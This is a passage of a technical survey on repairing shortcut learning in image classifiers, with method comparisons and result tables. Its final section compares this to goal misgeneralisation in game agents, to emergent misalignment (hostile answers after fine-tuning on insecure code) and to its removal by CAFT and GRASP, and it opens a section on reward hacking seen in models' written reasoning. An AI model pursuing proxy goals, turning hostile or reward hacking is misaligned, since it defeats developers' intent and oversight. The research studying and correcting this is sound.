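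In this model, covering a shortcut cannot make the worst group worse. Every uncovered shortcut misleads in that group, so the group's margin is the core's strength minus the strengths of all uncovered shortcuts. When one is covered, its strength is no longer subtracted. In the example, covering the watermark raises the worst margin from −2.5 to −1, although the prediction is still wrong.

Covering only the background would fix all four groups, because the core outweighs the watermark. In this model, covering the strongest shortcuts is enough if the core outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

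### Lost help and greater reliance

The classifier in the example relies on the background as much after the repair as before. In both cases, switching the background from helpful to misleading lowers the score for the correct class by 6 points. The classifier fails on the group after the repair because the watermark no longer compensates for the misleading background.

Counting changed predictions can misrepresent how much a classifier relies on the background. With a helpful watermark, switching the background lowers the margin by 6 both before the repair (from 6.5 to 0.5) and after it (from 5 to −1), but the prediction changes only after the repair. To find out whether reliance has grown, one should measure how much the switch changes the class score and compare that with the change from altering the core feature.

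The accuracy gaps on UrbanCars alone can't show whether suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another, but some of them fit one explanation better. After subsampling by background, accuracy with a misleading object was 56.2% if the background was helpful and 56.8% if it was not, compared with 86.5% and 29.3% under standard training. Both new figures are close to the midpoint of the old ones, as the model predicts when a repair removes a cue completely. CutMix looks more like a case of greater reliance. Accuracy where both cues mislead fell from 28.4% to 10.1%, and losing a helpful cue can't explain that drop, because neither cue was helpful there.

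When every cue always matches the label, covering one increases the others' share of the total weight. In one of Alavi's examples, a second shortcut's share rose from 0.467 to 0.548. But the core feature's share grew by the same factor, so the ratio between the two did not change.

Deep networks can also start relying on a cue they had barely used. In one of Alavi's cat-and-dog networks, randomising a faint grating in the images changed the score by only 0.08 on average. After retraining with the other three artifacts covered, randomising the grating changed the score by 2.97.

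### Bird photographs with two shortcuts

Alavi also tested the rule on the watermarked bird photographs. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. But accuracy in the worst group, where both were misleading, rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

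The background was the stronger cue, so covering it first gave the larger gain, as the model predicts. Once a cue was covered, whether it was misleading no longer mattered. With the background covered, for example, accuracy was 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading and 93.4% when both cues were.

Covering both shortcuts helped larger networks less, but it still improved their worst-group accuracy. Across six pretrained networks, that accuracy ranged from 54.7% for a small ResNet to 85.4% for a large CLIP model after ordinary fine-tuning, and from 97.1% to 99.4% with both shortcuts covered.

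### Where deep networks depart from the model

The cat-and-dog images with four artifacts were a harder test, because networks can reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone. Alavi trained networks with every possible set of artifacts covered and checked how each group changed when one more artifact was added to the set. Of 512 such changes, 371 were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction.

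However, groups that the model predicted would stay the same lost 8.5 points on average. In the model, the core feature is right in every test group. In real images, an unusual cat may look like a dog, and helpful artifacts can keep the prediction correct. With the strengths from the earlier example, a misleading core feature and two helpful shortcuts give a margin of −2 + 3 + 1.5 = 2.5, which falls to −2 when both shortcuts are covered. Most of the 8.5-point loss came from covering the last artifact, which left no helpful artifacts.

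Worst-group accuracy stayed low until all four artifacts were covered, averaging 0% with none covered, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. But the worst group's average margin rose at every step, so a partial repair can bring a classifier closer to the right answer even when its prediction is still wrong.

With eight artifacts, covering four gave no protection against the other four. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the uncovered artifacts were misleading.

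Editing only half of the training images also left much of the problem in place. A cue that matches the label 95% of the time still matches it about 72.5% of the time if half the images get a random version of the cue. Its strength in the simple model falls from 2.9 to about 1.0. When the edits covered all four artifacts, the cat-and-dog networks had a worst-group accuracy of 40.3% with half the images edited and 70.9% with all of them edited.

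### Edits that alter the core feature

An edit meant to change the background can damage the bird or replace it with another kind. If the label stays the same, training then teaches the network that the bird is unreliable. Let p be how often the core is right, R the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)). In the noisy version of the model, every group stays correct as long as the share of bad edits is below

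(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

With a core strength of 2, this limit is about 8% when only the watermark is uncovered and 50% when both shortcuts are covered, so a more complete repair tolerates more bad edits.

Real networks tolerated fewer faulty edits than the formula predicted. Alavi covered the background in the bird photographs, but in 5% of the edits also pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the unrepaired network's 66.5%. The formula had predicted a limit of 10% for this case. Alavi later revised it to 3% because class imbalance lowers the limit, and only 21% of the images show waterbirds.

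Bad edits do the most harm when the uncovered shortcuts match the label perfectly. In a simulation of that case, one bad edit among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this.

### Finding and generating the edits

Alavi's repair procedure, PEEL, includes a check for bad edits:

1. Propose edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
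2. Keep those that change the class score clearly more than harmless edits do, such as mirroring the image.
3. Check 50 accepted examples of each kind of edit. Drop the kind if, allowing for the small sample, more than 15% of its edits could be bad.
4. Retrain with the remaining kinds applied to every image, and repeat until no new kind passes.

On the bird photographs, leaving out step 3 reduced worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.6%. In a test with eight artifacts, measuring scores in step 2 identified all eight in every run. A version that counted changed predictions instead found nothing to repair in three of five runs, because the other artifacts outweighed whichever one had changed.

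A second version of PEEL proposes the edits automatically. One model describes images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, as well as images it classifies confidently. A language model then turns the differences between the two sets of descriptions into candidate edits. The table gives this version's worst-group accuracy with exact edits, which reuse the separate layers of composite images, and with edits made by an image generator.

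| Task and misleading cues | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds; background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds; background | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars; background and object | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA; gender | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Dog breeds; one location per breed | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% | 80.1% |
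| Dog breeds; several locations per breed | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

The exact edits show what is possible with nearly perfect tools, which are rarely available for real photographs. Generated edits seldom damaged the object, but on the bird and car images only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. The generator also never learned to remove the watermark. On CelebA, two of the three runs produced no usable edit.

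Letting a network generate its own edits worked even worse. Alavi trained one to change the classifier's answer, using CLIP to check that the subject was still recognisable. The network often painted over the subject instead of finding a shortcut, and the CLIP check passed 79% of the edits that destroyed the animal in the cat-and-dog images and 92% of those that altered the bird.

### MiMu

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce reliance on several shortcuts without naming any of them. They added watermarks to a nine-class version of ImageNet, using different words for each class and varying the size, colour and position. In a preliminary test, networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. Their method trains two vision transformers of the same design, one after the other.

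The training loss of the first network adds a penalty to the usual one:

−Σ y_k log p_k + λ · Σ (p_k − y_k)²

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The penalty is meant to discourage confident mistakes, which often accompany shortcuts. The second network learns from the labels and the first network's predictions. Its attention is how much it draws on each part of the image. During training, the method hides a random 10–20% of the positions in this attention. It also pulls the remaining attention towards that of the first network, so that the second doesn't rely on another strong shortcut. A final step adjusts the predicted probabilities to match how often the network is right.

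| Test images | Standard training | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Random backgrounds | 77.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Random watermarks | 73.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Both random | 74.2% | 77.9% | 78.7% |

Zhao and colleagues improved results on all three shifted tests with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and most of the gain came from the first network. The repaired network still lost about 19 points when both cues were random. Random hiding, like the lens network, can't distinguish a shortcut from a small core feature.

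### Choosing what to cover

Testing shortcuts one at a time can badly underestimate the risk. In one of Alavi's simulations, the model misclassified 32.5% of images when one cue was reversed and 28% when another was. With both reversed, it misclassified every image that had a reliable core feature. A test set should include combinations of the known artifacts, and the results should list each group separately. Reporting only the worst group's result would not show the losses in the bird experiment, and an average could hide them.

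When every artifact can't be covered at once, it is usually best to start with the one that changes the class score most. If only one artifact has labels, last-layer retraining is the more cautious choice, since on UrbanCars it widened the gap for the other artifact far less than subsampling did. Retraining the whole network makes more sense once the other artifacts have labels or reliable edits too.

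A repair that widens the gap can still be acceptable. In the worked example, covering the watermark harms images with a misleading background only if their watermark would have pointed to the right class. If these images have no watermark where the classifier will be used, their margin was already 2 − 3 = −1 before the repair, and the repair doesn't change it.

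## Checking a repair and choosing a method

Most repairs can fail in ways that a single test would miss, so judging one takes several tests. It makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. Measure accuracy on images without the artifact, before and after the repair.
2. Insert the artifact into those images, remove it from images that have it, and count the predictions that change.
3. Measure accuracy in every group, using unaltered images.
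4. Repeat tests 2 and 3 for every other cue the network might use, alone and in combination.
5. Test the classifier on images from a new source.

Accuracy on clean images shows whether the repair has damaged the classifier, but not whether the artifact still affects it. Pasting the artifact into clean images tests for that effect, provided the copy resembles the real artifact and doesn't cover the core feature. Adding the artifact and removing it can give different results, as they did after Nauta and colleagues inpainted the coloured patches in their training images.

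Overall accuracy can hide most of an artifact's effect. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues trained a network to recognise heart conditions from ECGs, 12-channel recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They added a constant signal to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings that showed a thickened main pumping chamber. When they added the signal to every test recording, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the false-alarm rate for that condition rose from 0% to 43%.

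Measuring accuracy for each group doesn't require pasting a copy of the artifact into images, but it does require artifact labels and enough images. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 images per group.

Tests for known cues miss any cue that nobody has thought of. Delzer and Bender found two such cues by accident. In one of their small samples of tissue images, every image partly covered by a black bar showed healthy tissue. In a sample of celebrity faces, background colour seemed to match hair colour. Small training sets can therefore contain shortcuts that arose by chance, and a repair aimed at another cue would leave them in place.

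Testing a classifier on images from a new source can expose shortcuts it relies on, unless the new source shares them. But accuracy may also fall for other reasons, such as different patients or labelling habits.

### Telling a repaired network from a confused one

If a repair removes the cue, clean accuracy stays roughly the same and accuracy on artifact-inserted images rises to nearly the same level. A repair that only disrupts the network also narrows the gap between the two accuracies, but partly by lowering clean accuracy.

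Pahde and colleagues provide examples of both. They tried to repair three kinds of network, using their skin images with the microscope circle, digestive-tract images with the timestamp, and brightened chest radiographs. The repairs were a penalty on masked pixels (RRR), a penalty on an artifact direction (RR-ClArC), projection of every image (P-ClArC), and projection of only the images that meet a condition (reactive). Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy with the artifact in every image.

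| Network and data | No repair | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin | 85% / 25% | 82% / 73% | 82% / 64% | 42% / 58% | 84% / 59% |
| VGG16, gut | 97% / 67% | 97% / 96% | 96% / 95% | 78% / 88% | 97% / 89% |
| VGG16, chest | 83% / 53% | Not tested | 83% / 82% | 77% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| ResNet-50, skin | 87% / 28% | 84% / 51% | 86% / 76% | 82% / 59% | 87% / 60% |
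| ResNet-50, gut | 97% / 62% | 97% / 82% | 97% / 96% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 92% |
| ResNet-50, chest | 81% / 44% | Not tested | 82% / 79% | 72% / 76% | 81% / 76% |
| Transformer, skin | 81% / 27% | 77% / 59% | 81% / 31% | 81% / 30% | 81% / 30% |
| Transformer, gut | 93% / 42% | 92% / 54% | 93% / 42% | 93% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Transformer, chest | 80% / 25% | Not tested | 80% / 31% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 32% |

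On the gut images, both penalties removed almost all of VGG16's reliance on the timestamp. On the skin images, P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on clean images, leaving it lower than on images with the circle. The reactive version kept clean accuracy at 84%, and accuracy on images with the circle stayed about the same, so the loss came from projecting images that had no circle.

Repairs to the transformers can fail in another way, by improving a measure of reliance while hardly changing the predictions. RR-ClArC reduced the skin transformer's measured sensitivity to the circle direction from 1.47 to 0.00, yet accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The measure covers only small changes along one estimated direction, so the network could still use the circle in other ways. To find affected images, Pahde and colleagues used a direction from the transformer's last layer.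 If they also applied the repairs at that layer, the network had probably already turned the circle into evidence for melanoma in earlier layers. RRR acts on pixels instead, and it helped the transformers most.

The methods ranked differently on the ECGs. Projection, with or without a condition, cut the false-alarm rate on recordings with the added signal from 43% to 2%, while RR-ClArC cut it to 9% and RRR to 32%. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96% throughout. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

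RRR needs masks, but they can be rough. Automatic masks for the microscope circle overlapped poorly with the true area, yet VGG16 reached 73% on images with the circle using either automatic or exact masks. ResNet-50 did worse with automatic masks (43%) than with exact ones (51%). All of these artifacts looked the same in training and testing, so real rulers or pacemakers would probably be harder to remove.

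A classifier can be equally accurate with and without the artifact and still rely on it. If it scores 60% on both sets, inserting the artifact may have turned 40% of the answers from right to wrong and another 40% from wrong to right. One should therefore compare the predictions image by image. Pasting a harmless shape of the same size in the same place helps show whether the artifact itself causes the changes. If the artifact changes more predictions than the harmless shape does, and the new answers favour the class the artifact accompanied in the training data, the network still uses the shortcut. If both change about as many predictions and the new answers are scattered across classes, the network is probably just sensitive to anything pasted there.

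### Five methods with eight counterexamples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under much harsher conditions than most earlier tests. They used the same five tasks and misleading cues as Bender and colleagues: squares, smiling, blond hair, cancer in tissue and ovarian follicles.

Each of the first four tasks has two training sets. In the two-sided version, the cue matches the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the one-sided version, it matches in 98% of the images of one class and 50% of the other. Each set has 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, so every rare group has eight training images and two validation images. The follicle set has 1,507 images in their natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

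A ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on each set and then repaired. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a repair that used true artifact labels, and the second is for one that used labels from SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps. Counterfactual distillation (CFKD) doesn't use artifact labels.

| Training set | Before | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
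|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 1.8 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 4.8 / 5.0 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 75.2 | 88.3 |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 50.0 / 45.2 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 34.1 / 18.8 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 32.6 / 12.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond, two-sided | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
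| Blond, one-sided | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Tissue, two-sided | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Tissue, one-sided | 42.1 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 60.5 / 57.5 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 | 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender judged CFKD the most consistent method mainly because of its accuracy averaged over the four groups, which ranked first on six of the nine sets and second on two. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was much smaller. It ranked first on four sets and averaged 63.4% over all nine, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC with true labels, 48.4% for Group DRO, 47.9% for P-ClArC and 35.8% for DFR. On the one-sided tissue set, CFKD lowered accuracy in the worst group, and Delzer and Bender could not tell why because judging generated tissue images takes expert knowledge.

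CFKD again used a classifier trained on balanced data as its teacher, which was help that the other methods did not have. Both researchers had also helped develop CFKD.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse 32 training images instead of held-out ones. Most of the networks already classified those images perfectly, which left almost no loss to reduce. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. But the follicle test set has only about 150 images, so a single image can change the worst-group accuracy by several points.

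### When two images decide

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine sets. Delzer and Bender had to outline most clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never matched the true groups. In the two-sided smiling set, SpRAy put 30 images in the rare group of serious faces with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there.

Label errors don't explain all the differences in the table. On the two-sided squares, only three of the 1,000 SpRAy labels were wrong, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 21.6 points higher with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones. Much of this variation probably comes from choosing among many versions of a repair with so few validation images.

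If a rare group has only two validation images, a classifier that gets 30% of the group right has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If someone tries 50 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one scores 100% on those two images.

The choice went wrong in this way several times. For P-ClArC on the one-sided blond set, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. For RR-ClArC on the two-sided smiling set, the noisy SpRAy labels were good enough to train the repair but not to choose it. One of the 20 leading candidates trained with these labels would have done about as well as the best repair with true labels, but another candidate had a higher validation score.

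A small labelling budget is probably best used on the validation set first. If the artifact can be pasted into images, adding it to ordinary validation images gives many more counterexamples. Otherwise, a method with few settings is safer. Delzer and Bender think having fewer settings is partly why Group DRO gave steadier results than RR-ClArC. CFKD doesn't need group accuracy to choose its settings, but it depends on the teacher and the generator.

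### Auditing the layers with ICON

Some cues, such as a patient's sex or a scanner setting, are hard to insert into an image. One can instead look for them in the activations. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) divide the variation in each layer's activations among a list of labelled concepts:

1. Put the concepts and the correct answer in one table, and standardise them and the activations.
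2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract this pair from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by weight. Credit each concept only with the variation that the concepts above it leave unexplained.
4. Add up each concept's credit and divide by the layer's total variation.

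The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1, so they are comparable between layers. ICON differs from a linear probe mainly in step 3. Suppose a network's activations follow a hospital marker, and the marker has a correlation of 0.6 with the patient's age. A probe can then predict 36% of the variation in age, even though the network doesn't use age. ICON assigns the marker its share first, which leaves no share for age.

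Rane and colleagues tested this on VGG16 networks trained with a microscope circle in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. Across these networks, the circle's share of the credit in the final class scores rose from about 0% to 43%. In a network that had never seen the circle in training, its share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the circle and melanoma were correlated at 0.94 in the test images, whereas a linear probe gave it up to 12%. The early layers encoded the circle in both clean and affected networks, but it persisted to the class scores only in the affected ones.

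They also audited a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a sex-balanced subset of the data, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller training set may explain some of that drop.

In simulations, ICON needed only about 250 labelled images to give stable results. It can't find unlisted concepts. If it leaves a large share of the network's output unexplained, a concept may be missing from the list, or the network may encode a concept non-linearly. In a brain-age network, for example, about 22% of the output was unexplained.

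The ranking in step 3 can also hide a real shortcut. In the hypothetical radiographs, the marker and pneumonia have a correlation of 0.9. If pneumonia ranks first, only 19% of the marker's variation remains to be attributed to the marker. An audit therefore works better on images in which the two are less correlated.

Rane and colleagues compared clean and affected networks, but not networks before and after a repair. For a repair, the artifact's share in the layers after the edit is the relevant measure, because a linear method such as LEACE would make the share small at the edited layer even if later layers could still recover the artifact. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with other tests, so ICON complements the insertion test but doesn't replace it.

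### Matching the method to the situation

The table below suggests where to start. It draws on results from many datasets, but all the methods were compared on only a few of them, so the decision to keep a repair should be based on the checks.

Computation and tuning time can decide between methods that perform about equally well. In Delzer and Bender's small experiments, fine-tuning after P-ClArC usually took one or two minutes and Group DRO took up to two hours, while CFKD took the most computation. RR-ClArC needed a long search for good settings. Bender and colleagues say that CFKD scales to several cues at once, but the five-way comparison had only one planted cue per dataset.

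For transformers, the weak results of RR-ClArC and projection are a reason to try editing the images first.

| Labels or other material | Retraining allowed | Can one mask the artifact? | Number of artifacts | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good copy of each artifact | Whole network | Yes | One or several | Paste onto every class, covering all artifacts together |
| A reliable edit for each artifact | Last layer only | Either | Several | Last Layer Ensemble |
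| Artifact labels for all training images, with dozens in the smallest group | Whole network | Either | One or a few | Subsampling, then Group DRO if too little data remains |
| Artifact labels for a held-out set with images from every group | Last layer only | Either | One | Last-layer retraining (DFR) |
| Artifact labels within one class | Later layers | No, as with a colour cast | One | RR-ClArC |
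| A mask for each affected image | Whole network | Yes | One | Edit the masked pixels, or RRR if the images must stay unchanged |
| Artifact labels within one class | None | Either | One or a few | Reactive projection |
| No artifact labels, but a good image generator and an expert | At least the last layer | Either | Unknown | CFKD |
| No artifact labels, but approved images without the artifact | None | Either | Unknown | Soft pruning (PCA-EGEM) |
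| A CLIP model misled by readable text | None | Yes | One | Blur the text, or switch off the heads that read it |

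## Shortcut repair as an analogy for correcting learned proxy goals

Unlike an image classifier, which only labels pictures, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions, for example to play a game or write a program. Training can give an agent a wrong goal in much the same way that it gives a classifier a shortcut. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, one that merely coincided with the intended goal in training.

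### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

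Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the failure formally. Let R be the intended reward, R′ the proxy, π the agent's behaviour, and π_R the behaviour that earns the most of R. Then

- in training, π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′
- in the new situations, π ≈ π_R′, which now differs from π_R.

An agent can also score badly because it is pursuing no goal at all, rather than the wrong one. To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely a system with a goal would be to take the agent's path with how likely a system without one would be to take it. They tested this in a small grid world where they had moved the goal. A path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for the path of an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

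The success rate alone can hide that an agent learned the wrong goal. An agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50% by bumping into it.

Finding out which proxy the agents had learned also took an experiment, because "run right" and "run to the wall at the end" fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Correcting only the critic might therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

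### Moving the coin in training

Varying the coin's position is the counterpart of pasting a watermark onto every class. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins and found that random placement in just 2% of the training levels made the agents run past the coin far less often, with larger shares helping more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that, without any fully random levels, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

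Even at two percent, a game that generates its own levels can supply many different counterexamples. The Waterbirds dataset has only a few images of waterbirds on land, so a classifier can easily memorise them.

Some proxies were harder to correct. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

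In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training did not specify whether colour or shape mattered, so one choice is right only because the developers intended it. Likewise, a classifier's core feature is the one its developers intended it to use.

A proxy can also be useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, which required keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Erasing its response to keys would be a poor repair, because the agent still needs some keys to open chests.

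### Letting a person choose the goal

Armstrong and colleagues corrected the CoinRun agent with a proprietary method called ACE, which doesn't need any rewards from the new levels:

1. Train the agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards, and save what it sees.
3. Produce two candidate rewards that agree on the training levels but differ on the new ones.
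4. Show a person one typical image for each candidate, and have the person choose.
5. Train the agent further on the new levels with the chosen reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that maximised the average of the two candidates, instead of having a person choose between them, got it in 65.42%. The method resembles counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a teacher judges edited images. Choosing was easy here because there were only two candidates and a person could see the difference between them. The agent also had access to levels where the coin was not at the end of the level.

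HappyFaces, a benchmark that Armstrong and Gorman introduced in 2022, is even closer to the watermark problem because an artifact, the word "happy" printed on pictures of faces, stands for the proxy goal. A classifier that should recognise the expression can read the word instead.

The other repairs also have rough counterparts:

| Repair of an image classifier | Counterpart for a learned goal |
|---|---|
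| Paste the artifact onto images of every class | Vary the proxy in training |
| Have a teacher judge edited images | Have a person choose between candidate goals |
| Project out the artifact direction | Remove a concept's direction from a language model's activations |
| Penalise reliance on the artifact | Block weight changes that would increase reliance on the concept |
| Penalise the relevance map | Penalise the model's written reasoning |

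### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

The evidence for the third and fourth rows comes from language models. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They built the training set by asking another model for code with hidden flaws, as if a malicious programmer had written it. When they presented the same kind of code as teaching material, the effect did not appear.

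*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats the link between a task (writing insecure code) and a malicious persona as a shortcut. Every training example combines the two, so fine-tuning can't separate them. The link comes from how the developers made the dataset, much as the factories' watermark became linked to cartons.

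Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires someone to identify the unwanted concept's direction in the model's activations. It then projects that direction out during fine-tuning, so the model can't lower its loss by using the concept. One version finds candidate directions with principal component analysis, and another uses a sparse autoencoder.

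Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the original model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, leaves the concept in place and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. It works with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction ΔW:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual.
2. Split each correction ΔW into parts of the form s·uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. Each part reads the direction v from the layer's input and writes the direction u into its output. Keep u and v from the part with the largest s.
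3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ.

Step 3 holds uᵀWv roughly constant. If it is 0.8 in the original model and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 3, GRASP keeps it near 0.8, whereas projecting u out of the layer's output would reduce it to 0. GRASP therefore can't remove a proxy that the model learned before fine-tuning began.

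The method doesn't need labels for the persona, but it assumes that the persona produces the largest part of ΔW. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples, the estimated directions match the true ones with a score of at least

1 − 2m / (a√r)

where 1 is a perfect match, a is the average strength of the persona's push on the weights, m is the strength of the task's push, and r is the number of distinct skills in the task. If the persona pushes five times as hard as a task with 16 skills, the score is at least 0.9. If both push equally hard and the task has four skills, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

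They argue that an unwanted persona has a strong effect on ΔW because the model initially gives a low probability to malice in every piece of code. That is plausible for a malicious persona but less so for a mundane proxy such as running to the right. If the task is simple, the largest part of ΔW may be the task itself, and GRASP would then block what the developers want the model to learn. They suggest inspecting the directions before deciding which to remove, so a person may still have to recognise the problem.

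### Three fine-tuning experiments

In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights on the insecure code, then collected 800 answers to eight general questions. The table's middle columns give the share of misaligned answers with and without incoherent ones removed. The last column gives the share of code completions that were vulnerable, which should stay high because writing such code was the task.

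| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | Not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | Not reported | 87.3% |
| Blocking a labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Blocking a labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
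| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment while keeping most of the task performance. It performed the task about as well as CAFT after two passes through the data, and clearly better after three. None of its 800 answers were misaligned, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or higher on questions unlike the eight tested.

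The labelled direction was the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers, the same estimate as a Pattern-CAV. Blocking it worked at first, but much of the misalignment returned in the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona along new directions. A classifier could restore a shortcut in the same way if a repair let its earlier layers change.

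The second experiment used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 22 answers to about 4. GRASP didn't change how closely the model followed its training on medical questions (2.28 out of 5). Projecting the direction out of the finished model reduced misalignment to 0.3% but lowered the medical score to 1.18 and led to 65 refusals. Projection can similarly harm a classifier's performance on clean images. A CAFT-style variant that used GRASP's directions had the best medical score (2.85), with 1.3% misaligned answers.

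The third dataset was closer to ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning, and measured the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics. This probability rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the drift. The quality of the model's financial advice, its intended task, fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP, so GRASP only limited the damage from training on this dataset.

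In all three experiments, the researchers knew which unwanted trait to measure. GRASP found the direction without labels, but the tests wouldn't have revealed a trait nobody was looking for.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Google analysed a training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning.

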